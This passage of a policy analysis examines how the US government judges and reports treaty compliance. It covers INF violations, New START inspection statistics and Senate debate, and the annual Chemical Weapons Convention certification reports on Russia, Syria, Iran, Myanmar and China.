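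The comparison was even less detailed. Most of it concerned one disputed group of missiles, and its overall judgement was a single sentence saying that the treaty's achievements had, on balance, strengthened Western security. The committee had called for a report on compliance "and the Military Significance of Treaty Violations," but the executive branch dropped those words from the title. Hafemeister thought the report should have estimated what the destroyed warheads could have done to targets in allied countries. He pointed out that the committee's own study of START I had modelled a nuclear exchange to calculate which forces would survive with and without violations.

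Hafemeister was not a neutral judge of the response, because it answered a request from his own office. Between 1990 and 1992 he was one of the two professional staff members who examined arms control treaties for the committee's Democratic majority. He also argues that the INF Treaty was necessary for a peaceful end to the Cold War. The number of missiles destroyed cannot establish that claim, so officials had good reason to leave it out.

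Clinton (1993) partly explained how the administration had prepared the report in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Soviet Treaty Compliance*, saying that the report's judgements came from earlier reports by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which at the time prepared the reports required by statute. Since those earlier reports concentrated on violations, a document based on them was likely to do the same. The administration had also been in office for only about ten weeks when the 180 days ran out, although Clinton's letter is dated 13 May, about six weeks later. Page counts can also mislead, because explaining a disputed violation may take a page, while recording the destruction of 654 SS-20s takes a line.

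None of this explains why the report's comparison of military significance was so short. Clinton wrote in his letter that the report covers violations and how they were resolved, but he did not mention the comparison. A senator could learn a good deal about Soviet violations from the unclassified report, but very little about how much they mattered. Clinton also sent a classified version, which may have gone further.

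### Six violations of the INF Treaty

The violations were mostly procedural. The INF Treaty allowed the Soviets to carry missiles on their launchers only at repair or elimination facilities, but they also did so when moving missiles between sites. The Soviets themselves notified the United States of nearly 200 such trips. They changed the practice after discussions in the commission that handled disputes under the treaty.

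Two other violations involved information the Soviets owed the United States. Their first declarations, in the summer of 1988, contained errors that they later corrected. They also moved training launchers without giving notice, at first because they disagreed that the treaty required it.

Another two involved missiles in the wrong place. In one, the pair of SS-12s was found at the Saryozek base. In the other, the Soviets, for convenience, briefly parked some SS-20 missiles and launchers just outside two sites where they were destroying missiles by launching them. The solution was to redraw the boundaries of the sites.

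The last violation interfered with an inspection. US inspectors kept a permanent watch at the exit of a missile factory in Votkinsk, where they x-rayed departing missiles with a machine called Cargoscan. The Soviets objected to the American procedures and refused to let the inspectors use the machine for ten days in March 1990. The United States changed the procedures, and the Soviets accepted them.

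Hafemeister concludes that none of the six violations was militarily significant and blames most of them on sloppiness at a time when the Soviet state was falling apart. All six still fail strict compliance. The 200 trips might also count as one of Baker's patterns of marginal violations. If so, verification worked as Baker wanted, because the United States knew about the trips and got them stopped.

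The Cargoscan dispute is harder to dismiss. The 2010 committee report explains that inspectors were at Votkinsk to distinguish missiles banned by the INF Treaty from the stages of legal long-range missiles. Refusing an inspection does not enlarge a country's arsenal, but it can hide an increase. If the refusal had lasted for months, the United States would have had more trouble showing that no banned missiles were leaving the factory.

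A similar dispute arose after the 1993 report. Mark Schneider (2014) describes it in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, an article mainly about later Russian missiles. On 25 December 1993 a missile left Votkinsk that Russia said was a training model of a long-range missile. Russia refused to let the inspectors use all the procedures the treaty allowed, and the US government concluded that it had broken several provisions. The two countries settled the matter by replacing the right to image the contents of a missile's canister with "selective imaging." Schneider, a persistent critic of Russia's record, considers this violation much more serious than the early Soviet ones, which he calls "minor." He argues that the settlement amended the treaty in practice without the Senate's consent.

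### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

The 1993 report also listed a probable violation, the most troubling of the INF cases. The treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles by November 1989. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own. The United States then learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all had them. Together the three countries had 72, compared with the 239 that the Soviets had declared and destroyed.

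The Soviet government said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles and barred it from producing more, which in effect banned transfers after signature. The treaty was less clear about missiles that already belonged to an ally, and none of the three countries was a party.

In September 1991 the US government reported that the Soviet Union had cooperated with the three countries under an undisclosed program and had negotiated in bad faith. It also found that the Soviets had probably violated the elimination rules by not following the treaty's procedures for destroying the missiles' reentry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads.

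West Germany, however, owned Pershing I missiles under joint control with the United States, and the Americans did not want to discuss them during the negotiations. This was partly why the Americans had not asked about similar Soviet arrangements, according to the committee's report on START I, which Hafemeister quotes. West Germany later destroyed the Pershings.

American monitoring also missed the SS-23s. The treaty had been in force for more than a year and a half when East Germany revealed that it had them. If 72 missiles with ranges of at least 500 kilometers were militarily significant in Europe, verification of the INF Treaty had failed by Nitze's definition. If they were not, verification met his standard even though the Soviets had kept nearly a quarter of the known SS-23s out of their declaration. A comparison of military significance would have had to address whether the missiles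 were significant, but the 1993 report said only that the United States was concerned about them and was still seeking their destruction.

By then the Bush administration had decided not to hold up START I over the missiles. It told Senator Larry Pressler in 1992 that the German, Czech and Slovak governments had said they would destroy theirs, while Bulgaria had made conflicting statements. Waiting for all of them to destroy their missiles would have delayed the benefits of a much larger treaty.

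### A violation that depended on geology

A country can fail the strict compliance test through any violation, so a small measurement error can decide whether it passes. This happened with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the seismic waves they produced. An explosion of a given size produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others, so analysts had to correct for the differences between the US test site in Nevada and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. If the correction was too small, Soviet tests would look larger than they were.

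According to Hafemeister, US agencies split evenly in 1987 on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought they had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreed. President Reagan agreed with the first three and charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation, as he had already done in a December 1985 report that Schneider quotes.

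In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk with CORRTEX, which uses a cable placed close to the blast. The results supported the larger correction that the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had proposed. The George H. W. Bush administration withdrew the charge in 1990.

Hafemeister believes that the 1987 finding was political, intended to relieve pressure on the United States to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He saw the debate firsthand as the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, but his department was also one of the agencies that lost the argument. The agencies could have disagreed in good faith because they used different corrections. The official US record included a likely violation for several years before the government withdrew the finding. A test slightly over 150 kilotons would have broken the treaty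 but would have been hard to call militarily significant.

### What random inspections can detect

Inspections raise a similar problem, and a little probability shows why. Suppose that a share *p* of a country's missiles carries undeclared warheads and that inspectors check *n* missiles at random. The chance that a single inspection finds nothing wrong is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore:

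1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

New START allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. If 5% of the missiles carried undeclared warheads, ten inspections would have a 40% chance of finding at least one. Twenty inspections, or two years' worth, would have a 64% chance, and it would take 45 to reach 90%.

| Share of missiles in violation | 10 inspections | 20 inspections | 50 inspections |
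|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

These percentages depend on how many missiles are in violation, not on how many warheads those missiles carry, so they don't show whether a violation is militarily significant. If 5% of the missiles in a force of 400 each carried two extra warheads, the country would be hiding 40 warheads, far fewer than Perry's "many hundreds." To hide 400 at two per missile, it would have to use half its missiles, and ten random inspections would have about one chance in a thousand of missing them all. If it instead put four extra warheads on each of 100 missiles, ten inspections would still have a 94% chance of finding a violation.

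Ten inspections a year can therefore be quite good at detecting a large violation but poor at detecting a small one. If one of the 400 missiles carried an extra warhead, the chance of finding it in a year would be 2.5%. That could be acceptable for Nitze's purposes if the United States could still respond in time to the larger violations it detected. But inspectors could not confirm strict compliance unless they checked nearly every missile.

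Ten clean inspections make it more likely that a country is complying, but they don't prove it. Suppose an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that 5% of the country's missiles are in violation and that none are. After ten clean inspections, the probability of a violation falls from 50% to about 37%. After twenty, it is about 26%.

The calculation also assumes that every missile is equally likely to be inspected. Under New START, the inspectors named a base and then chose one missile there. They could not inspect submarines at sea or mobile missiles on patrol, so Russia could have put extra warheads on those. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought Russia would find this difficult to keep up. Missiles have to return for maintenance, and Russia had to stop removing them from a base within an hour after the inspectors named it. Each missile also had its own identification number,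 which would help the United States notice if some were always away.

Inspection results can be unclear, contrary to another assumption. Russia had sometimes placed covers over the front of its missiles that made the reentry vehicles underneath hard to count. Even an accurate count could be ambiguous. If Russia declared three warheads on one missile and five on others of the same type, and inspectors found five on the missile declared to have three, the cause could be cheating or a clerical error. The committee thought that several such findings would suggest systematic cheating but might still not prove it.

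In other respects the calculation understates the chance of detection, because it leaves out satellites, regular data exchanges and the notices Russia had to send when it moved missiles. A government deciding whether to cheat would have to consider all of these together.

### How senators judged New START

Both sides in the 2010 debate discussed the same ten inspections. The committee's majority acknowledged that the United States would have difficulty determining exactly how many deployed warheads Russia had, or how many mobile missiles it held in reserve. It still concluded that the treaty was effectively verifiable, as long as the government gave monitoring a high priority. It wrote that no arms control treaty comes with an assurance of perfect compliance or verification. Countries sometimes fall short even when they are trying to comply, because a rule is unclear or hard to carry out.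 The strict compliance standard for chemical weapons does not excuse such failures.

The majority thought Nitze's definition left out the most useful effect of verification, which is to discourage cheating. It argued that Russia had little to gain from cheating, because its forces were likely to shrink for economic reasons with or without the treaty and it could legally build up a reserve of missiles. If Russia were caught, the United States could quickly load more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Given that risk, the majority expected that a few years of clean inspections would provide confidence that no significant cheating was taking place.

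Five Republican senators, led by James Risch of Idaho, said in a dissent that the United States should have "absolute confidence" in its ability to monitor Russia and verify compliance. They argued that ten inspections a year would cover only 2 or 3% of the missile force and could not show whether Russia was keeping to 1,550 warheads overall. Senator Mike Enzi likewise said on the floor that "we must require full verification," according to the Congressional Record.

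The dissenters' argument from the percentage of missiles inspected is statistically weaker than it sounds. When the force is large, the chance of finding a widespread violation depends mainly on how many missiles inspectors check, not what fraction of the force they check, just as a survey of 1,000 people can describe a large country. But the senators were right that ten inspections could not verify the exact total. A year of random inspections would also have roughly a 2 or 3% chance of finding a violation confined to one missile, which is the chance that matters if Russia must comply strictly.

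Their comparison with START I was stronger. That treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the United States could count missiles by satellite and multiply. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate in principle but much harder to check from space. It also ended the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and no longer required a broad exchange of missile test data. The United States had carried out about 600 inspections under START I, while New START allowed at most 180 in ten years. The majority replied that some of the new inspections combined two of the old ones and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

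The dissenters also wrote that Russia had violated START I repeatedly, right up to the treaty's expiration in December 2009. The majority did not deny the disputes, but said they concerned such matters as where weapons could be kept and how to destroy them, not how many missiles each country had. It thought Russia had more likely been trying to save money than to keep extra forces. The dissenters and the majority could both find support in the same history because the dissenters were looking for any violation and the majority for a militarily significant one.

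A demand for absolute confidence would have ruled out earlier treaties as well. In 1992 Gates, then director of central intelligence, told the Senate that his agencies would have difficulty counting Russian warheads and reserve mobile missiles under START I, but the Senate still approved the treaty. The dissenters' best answer was that, with fewer weapons on each side, a given amount of cheating would now bring a larger advantage. The committee had made the same point about START II in 1995.

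The two sides also disagreed about the alternative to New START. The majority said that START I's inspections had ended with the treaty, that neither government had proposed extending it, and that the choice was now between New START's inspections and none. The dissenters replied that START I had allowed a five-year extension, which the Obama administration had not used. They had also voted in committee for a bill by Richard Lugar to keep inspections going, but said the administration had shown no interest.

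## Annual country-by-country certification under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Because there were so many countries to watch, the Senate's Condition 10 requires the president to judge individual countries' compliance every year, whereas for New START the Senate later relied on one statement about one rival. The State Department writes the judgements and releases an unclassified version, known as the Condition 10(C) report after the paragraph that requires it.

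### What condition 10 requires

Besides setting the strict compliance standard, condition 10 calls for briefings to Congress. Because the intelligence agencies have low confidence in their monitoring, the Senate "expects" the executive branch to offer at least four a year to the Foreign Relations Committee and its House counterpart. Officials should describe compliance issues before raising them at meetings of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and again within 30 days afterward. They should also describe any presidential finding of noncompliance within 30 days. This wording is softer than that for the annual report, which the president "shall submit on January 1 of each year," although the Senate declared all the conditions binding.

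The annual report covers the countries in the intelligence community's monitoring strategy, which sets the agencies' priorities for tracking weapons of mass destruction. The president certifies which of these countries are in compliance. For each of the others, he must identify and assess every compliance issue and determine its military significance. He must also list what the United States has done about it and assess how the country responded. Such steps include publicizing the activity, seeking a high-level meeting or starting a challenge inspection, in which one member demands that inspectors visit a suspicious site in another.

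Countries outside the monitoring strategy need no certification, so a country's absence from the report does not mean that the United States has found it compliant. In 2023, for example, 68 members had not told the OPCW that they had passed all the laws it considers basic, and Tonga had not submitted a declaration due in 2003. These lapses fall short of strict compliance, but the State Department lists them in the report's introduction without assessing each country individually. The report also does not assess the compliance of Egypt, Israel, North Korea or South Sudan, which had not joined the convention and were not bound by it.

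The executive branch writes the monitoring strategy, so it could avoid an awkward judgement about a country by dropping that country from the strategy. To guard against this, the Senate required reports to keep covering any country that has appeared in one, even after it leaves the strategy, unless the president has certified its compliance in each of the previous two years.

The Senate also limited secrecy in the report, which the president submits in classified and unclassified versions. If an intelligence official has publicly identified a country as having or seeking chemical weapons, any certification that the country complies must be unclassified, so the president cannot clear it only in the classified version.

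The director of central intelligence submits a separate annual report. It must give the intelligence agencies' level of confidence in each monitoring task and cover new chemical agents, trade in relevant chemicals and weapons work by terrorist groups. A classified annex, for the two intelligence committees only, lists what the government spends on monitoring. The report could show that the agencies doubt they could find a hidden stockpile in a country the president has certified.

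### The published record

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011) discussed six countries: China, Denmark, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Russia. Denmark was included because a factory there produced nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapons agent, as an intermediate in making a painkiller for children with cancer who were allergic to natural opiates. The factory made more than 10 kilograms of the agent in a reactor larger than 100 liters, so it may have met the convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Denmark discovered the problem, reported it to the OPCW and ordered the factory to stop. The department called this conduct "transparent and responsible" and left open whether Denmark had broken any rule. It thus gave credit for good intentions, which the Senate's standard excludes.

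Iraq and Libya had admitted to having chemical weapons but were behind in destroying them. Iraq's were in sealed bunkers with incomplete records, so it had trouble planning their destruction. Libya had repeatedly postponed its deadlines. The department nevertheless called Libya's disclosures and the destruction it had carried out "significant steps" toward full compliance. After Muammar Gaddafi's government collapsed in 2011, the new authorities found 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs filled with sulfur mustard. The discovery justified the intelligence agencies' low confidence, since the unclassified report that August had not raised the possibility of a hidden stockpile in Libya.

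The U.S. State Department's *Compliance With the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2017) recorded that by March 2017 the list was down to Iran, Russia and Syria, none of which the department certified as compliant. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance With the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2018) listed the same three countries, but the United States now certified that Russia and Syria were "in non-compliance." According to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022), the United States did the same for Iran in November 2018 and for Myanmar, which the reports call Burma, in 2019, and announced in 2021 that it could not certify China's compliance. All five countries had the same status in the U.S. State Department's *Condition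 (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024).

| | 2011 | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | August | March | March or April | April | April |
| Russia | "unable to ascertain" | not certified | non-compliance | non-compliance | non-compliance |
| Syria | not yet a member | not certified | non-compliance | non-compliance | non-compliance |
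| Iran | "cannot certify" | "cannot certify" | "cannot certify" (non-compliance from November) | non-compliance | non-compliance |
| Myanmar | not yet a member | not listed | not listed | non-compliance | non-compliance |
| China | past program accurately declared; one open question | not listed | not listed | "cannot certify" | "cannot certify" |

Every report in the table missed the 1 January deadline, by between two and eight months. So did three others. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) is dated April, and the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2019) is dated 15 April. The 2020 report became public on 18 June, according to The Washington Times (2020), though Congress may have received it earlier. (The newspaper wrote that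 "congressional legislation" required the report, a common confusion with the separate statutory compliance report.)

The department reports on the calendar year, which makes it almost impossible to meet the deadline of 1 January, the day after the period ends. Condition 10 does not specify a reporting period, so the department could end the period in September instead. It has little reason to hurry, because condition 10 sets no penalty for lateness.

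In 2018, the delay past 1 January allowed the department to cite the nerve agent attack in England on 4 March against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter. One published copy of the report is dated 1 March, which must be wrong, since the text discusses the attack. Later reports date the findings on Russia and Syria to April.

### What "cannot certify" means

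The U.S. State Department's yearly statutory report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), defines the terms the department uses for all arms control agreements. A "violation" is conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a country's obligations, and a finding of "non-compliance" means the same thing. The weaker term "compliance concern" means that the government has reason to believe a country may not have complied, but the facts or the law remain uncertain and the government has made no determination.

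The Condition 10(C) reports do not define "cannot certify," but the phrase is consistent with a concern about compliance. In 2017, for instance, the department wrote that it had insufficient information to tell whether some Iranian facilities were making chemical agents, so it withheld certification but did not accuse Iran of a violation.

The two kinds of report can therefore present the same uncertainty quite differently. In its statutory report in 2025, the department discussed Myanmar's past nuclear work and concluded that the evidence "does not support a conclusion" that Myanmar had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, though it was still worried about Myanmar's lack of openness. If condition 10 applied to nuclear weapons, that worry might have been enough to leave Myanmar uncertified. Because the president needs grounds to clear a country under condition 10, a suspicious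 senator will prefer it to the statutory wording, which better suits a government that wants to avoid a diplomatic dispute.

Under Condition 10, the president certifies only the countries that comply. The department added certifications of noncompliance in 2018. This made its reports clearer, because "not certified" had covered both countries whose compliance was hard to judge and countries that the United States believed were violating the convention. For example, the department did not certify Syria in noncompliance until April 2018, although the United States assesses that the Syrian government used chlorine and sarin repeatedly from 2014.

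The wording of the findings has depended on more than the evidence. In 2011 the department assessed that Russia's declaration of its chemical weapons stockpile was incomplete, but formally found that it was "unable to ascertain" whether Russia had met its obligations. It also wrote that Iran had "probably failed" to declare and destroy some of its production equipment, but concluded only that it could not certify Iran's compliance.

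Early in 2018 the department could not certify that Iran had declared its production facilities and its transfers of chemical weapons, or that it kept no secret stockpile. In November the department went further and certified noncompliance. On 22 November the US ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, told a meeting in The Hague that Iran had failed to report a plant for filling aerial bombs, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). Most of the evidence the department later published was old. It believed Iran had sent mustard-filled weapons to Libya in 1987, and the Libyan shells had turned up in 2011 in cases with Persian markings. UN inspectors in Iraq had found 165 mustard-filled mortar rounds of apparently Iranian origin in 1991.

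The classified version may contain newer evidence. The department may also have stopped waiting for Iran to explain, since the two governments had last discussed the subject in 2004. The formal 2019 finding no longer included a secret stockpile, so the department had become more certain about a narrower set of charges.

### The grounds for each country

The case against Myanmar concerns a weapons program from the 1980s. The department says that Myanmar made sulfur mustard at a site near Tonbo and that most of the original buildings are still there. When Myanmar joined the convention in 2015, it declared no chemical weapons and no production facilities. In September 2020, American officials gave its government photographs of the program's director, the mustard reactor and a bomb being filled. The civilian government had seemed willing to cooperate, but the military never admitted to the program,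 and talks stopped after it seized power in February 2021. The department is concerned that some weapons may remain but does not claim to know whether any do.

China's compliance is less clear. In 2011 the department said that China had accurately declared its old weapons program and that the remaining question was whether a pharmaceutical factory should have declared a small amount of nitrogen mustard. Later reports concern military research into toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents," drugs such as fentanyl that can incapacitate or kill. The convention allows research on dangerous chemicals for medicine and for protection against chemical weapons, so whether a laboratory's work is legal can depend on its purpose. The department has not said that China's purpose is to make weapons. When American officials raised the subject in November 2023, Chinese officials replied that China does not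 use fentanyl for law enforcement.

Similar research contributed to the finding on Iran. In 2022 the department listed Iran's work on such drugs as a concern, separate from its findings of noncompliance, but by 2024 it was citing the work as one of its grounds for finding Iran noncompliant. The department reported that an Iranian military university had tried in 2014 to buy more than 10,000 effective doses of medetomidine, a sedative, from Chinese exporters. In September 2023 a group claiming to be hackers opposed to the Iranian government published what appeared to be the university's plans for grenades that would spread the drug. Iran's other three violations are its incomplete declarations of the transfer to Libya, its riot control agents and its production facilities.

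Russia declared almost 40,000 metric tons of chemical agents and finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The attack on the Skripals came less than six months later. According to the State Department, officers of Russia's Federal Security Service poisoned the opposition leader Aleksey Navalny with another Novichok nerve agent in August 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. The department argues that the poisonings show that Russia never declared its whole stockpile. The two governments also disagree about which facilities Russia has to declare. Russia says it must declare only those it used "primarily for" developing chemical weapons, while the United States says that all development and testing sites count. The department had described the same disagreement in 2011, when it was not yet willing to find Russia in noncompliance.

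Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force. The State Department's 2024 report counted more than fifty chemical attacks by the Syrian government since then. International investigators had attributed nine to the government. The American figure relies partly on intelligence that other countries cannot check, while the investigators named a culprit only when their own work supported the finding. Syria's declaration was also incomplete. OPCW staff who took samples there in April 2023 found traces of several chemical warfare agents that Syria had not declared.

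President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In a statement to the OPCW the following July, the United States (2025) spoke of "turning the page in Syria." In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on speeding up the destruction of any chemical weapons left in the country (OPCW 2026). The new government did not carry out Assad's attacks, but it inherited his undeclared weapons. Under the strict standard, Syria could not be certified until the government had declared and destroyed them, even if it cooperated. If the intelligence agencies removed Syria from their monitoring strategy before then, the two-year rule would keep it in the report.

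### Russia's use of chemicals in Ukraine

In April 2024 the State Department found that Russia had repeatedly used tear gas in Ukraine as a method of warfare, which the convention forbids. Part of the evidence came from a May 2023 broadcast on Russian state television. It showed a drone dropping a grenade into a trench and soldiers running out of the smoke, while a Russian soldier described using tear gas to force Ukrainian troops into the open. In December 2023 a Russian naval infantry brigade announced on Telegram that it was dropping such grenades.

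The department wrote that armed forces may sometimes use riot control agents without using them as a method of warfare, but that using them "against combatants on the battlefield in an armed conflict" is a violation. The distinction also matters to the United States because President Clinton certified an exception for peacekeeping in 1997. Russia was fighting its own war and could not claim to be peacekeeping, but another government might try to apply the American exception too broadly.

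Ukraine told the OPCW in November 2023 that Russian troops were adding chloropicrin, a poisonous chemical that the convention lists by name, to tear gas grenades. The State Department called such reports a concern in its April 2024 report, which Overt Defense's *United States* (2024) described on 10 April. On 1 May the department announced sanctions on more than 280 people and organizations linked to Russia, which it accused of using chloropicrin in violation of the convention (Verma, 2024).

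A concern thus became an accusation within about three weeks. The report was supposed to cover information only through 31 December 2023, which could explain why it stopped short of an accusation. But the department does not always observe its cutoff. It mentioned Navalny's death in February 2024 in the same report, and in 2018 it based a finding on an attack that took place after the reporting period. The government may not have finished its determination on chloropicrin when the report went out, or it may have preferred to announce it with the sanctions. Either way, a senator who relied only on the annual report would have had an outdated account by May, though the quarterly briefings could have filled the gap.

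By July 2025 the United States was calling Russia's use of chloropicrin a clear violation. It told the OPCW that the organization's own work had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front lines in Ukraine. The United States had also determined that Sudan used chemical weapons, and Sudan had set up a committee to investigate.

### What the reports leave out

The public reports of 2011, 2022 and 2024 do not determine the military significance of any violation, although condition 10 requires them to do so for each compliance issue. The classified versions may include these determinations. The department has certified in noncompliance both a country that did not declare a factory from the 1980s and Russia, which has an active weapons program, but the public reports do not indicate whether the two violations matter equally.

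Those three reports also do not mention any American request for a challenge inspection, the first step that the Senate listed. Since at least 2018 the department has said that it prefers to start with diplomacy in most cases. That is reasonable for a country like Denmark, but it is harder to defend for Iran, with which the department recorded no discussions of compliance between 2004 and the end of 2023. But if a challenge inspection found nothing, perhaps because the country had moved the evidence, the accused government could claim that the inspectors had cleared it.

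Condition 5 also restricts sharing US intelligence with the OPCW. The president must first certify that procedures are in place to protect its sources, and officials must remove anything that could reveal them. The director of central intelligence may waive this for vital national security reasons. Inspectors can search much more effectively if they know where to look, but the United States may be especially reluctant to share the most useful details.

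The United States has mostly responded to noncompliance with public pressure and votes, which the department can report under the paragraph on American responses. In 2021 the United States and 44 other countries formally asked Russia to explain the poisoning of Navalny, and complained that the reply did not answer their questions. That April the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first time they had done this to any country. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time. Neither country had come into compliance by the end of 2023.

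### Limits on inspections in the United States

The State Department assesses American compliance in its statutory report; Condition 10 does not require the president to do so. In 2025 the department found the United States in full compliance. The country destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023. The convention's deadline, which the Senate cited in its 1997 resolution, was April 2007, though members could receive extensions. American chemical plants above certain thresholds must file yearly declarations and admit OPCW inspectors.

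Under the Senate's condition 28, if the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative search warrant from a federal magistrate judge before the inspection can take place. American courts can generally grant such a warrant as part of a neutral inspection program, without evidence of a crime. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, which must be based on probable cause and describe the place to search and the things to seize.

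The second requirement could cause trouble because a foreign government that demands a challenge inspection may have good intelligence but be unwilling to show it to an American judge. Even if the judge eventually agrees, the delay gives the owner time to remove evidence. But signing a treaty does not let the president waive the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The Arms Control Association describes condition 28 as a response to this constitutional concern. The convention's verification annex also lets a country consider constitutional limits on searches when deciding how much access to give during a challenge inspection. Without a warrant procedure, a company might have persuaded a court to block an inspection altogether.

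Other countries could copy the American warrant requirement, and it might shield their violations more effectively than it protects Americans' privacy. An independent judge can order an unwilling owner to admit inspectors, but a government that controls its judges could use the requirement to refuse an inspection and blame the court.

The objection is stronger against condition 18, which bars any sample taken in the United States from going to a foreign laboratory. Besides revealing whether a plant makes weapons, a chemical sample may show a competitor which ingredients or catalysts a company uses, and American courts can do little to protect it once it is abroad. Keeping the sample in an American laboratory reduces that risk, but other countries must then trust a result from the country under inspection.

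The United States has relied on analysis outside the accused country when making its own accusations. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden identified the nerve agent in the Navalny case. In Syria, the OPCW collected samples in 2018, and two of its designated laboratories found a chemical that could have come from the breakdown of a nerve agent. If Syria had adopted a rule like condition 18, its own laboratories would have analyzed the evidence against it. Syria could not easily have insisted on such a rule because it had special obligations under a UN Security Council resolution. Most members have no such obligations, and American officials would have difficulty objecting if one of them adopted the rule.

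Condition 16 applies if the president finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee has deliberately disclosed an American company's confidential business information after an inspection, causing the company a financial loss. The president must notify Congress within 30 days after the government receives the information. He then has 270 days to certify that the OPCW's director-general has waived the employee's legal immunity, so that the employee can be taken to court. If he cannot certify this, the United States withholds part of its contribution until the immunity is waived or the company is satisfied with some other solution.

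Companies have a fair claim to this protection. The Danish case shows that the convention covers ordinary drug factories, whose owners have no interest in weapons and could lose a great deal if a process became public. Condition 16 also allows inspectors to enter the plant and take samples. If other countries copied it, they would damage verification less than if they copied condition 18, unless several large contributors withheld money at the same time and left the OPCW short of funds for inspections.

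## Annual compliance reports under New START

The New START condition on annual reports, also numbered 10, is easier to meet than the chemical weapons one because it covers only Russia and its 31 January deadline leaves a month after the end of the year to finish the report. The State Department released its reports for 2022 and 2023 on the day they were due. Condition 10 also specifies what the president must send if unable to certify compliance.

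### The five parts of condition 10

Under part A, the president gives the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees details of each side's reductions during the previous year. Part B, as printed in the Congressional Record, requires a certification that Russia is complying with the treaty's terms, "or a detailed discussion of any noncompliance."

Part C concerns weapons that a country removes from the count by destroying them or converting them to uses the treaty does not limit. The president certifies that the methods of destruction and conversion have not created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose. If he cannot certify this, he lists the doubtful methods that Russia has demonstrated and explains what the United States has done about each.

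Part D addresses how well the treaty's transparency measures are working, including whether either side encrypted its telemetry and how useful the telemetry exchanges were. Part E addresses whether a strategic imbalance endangers US national security.

The word "or" in part B lets a president tell the truth without breaching the condition. If the Senate had simply required a certification of compliance every January, a president who knew of a violation would have had to certify something false or fail to certify at all. Under the actual text, he meets the requirement by describing the violation. But he can also describe the same violation year after year, and condition 10 asks nothing further of him. (Condition 1 does, but only if he determines that a violation threatens national security.)

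The certification in part B covers all the terms of the treaty, so any violation can prevent it, whether a cancelled meeting or a hidden missile. Part E covers the military consequences. A single report can therefore find that Russia is violating the treaty and that the strategic balance is unharmed, as the report published in January 2025 did.

The Senate gave the president the duty of certifying whether Russia was complying, but Obama delegated it to the secretary of state in November 2011, before the first report was due. Six weeks later the secretary passed it to the under secretary for arms control, an official below cabinet rank, according to the U.S. State Department's January 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*.

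### From the first report to the pause in inspections

The first report was due on 31 January 2012, almost a year after the treaty took effect. For the next eight years the treaty worked much as its supporters had hoped. The United States and Russia both met the February 2018 deadline for coming within the treaty's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The United States and Russia also used almost all of their inspection rights. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law, gives the State Department's count of 328 on-site inspections and 25,449 notifications by February 2023. All 328 inspections took place before inspections stopped in March 2020. Each side could make 18 a year, so together they could make 324 in nine years.

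The State Department certified that Russia was in compliance with New START as of 31 December 2019, according to *Russia Continues to Comply With New START Treaty* (2020), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The United States first accused Russia of violating the treaty in January 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The two governments agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Because both sides had agreed to the pause, the State Department had no grounds to accuse Russia of violating the treaty by halting inspections. But American inspectors could not examine any Russian missiles, just as if Russia had refused to admit them.

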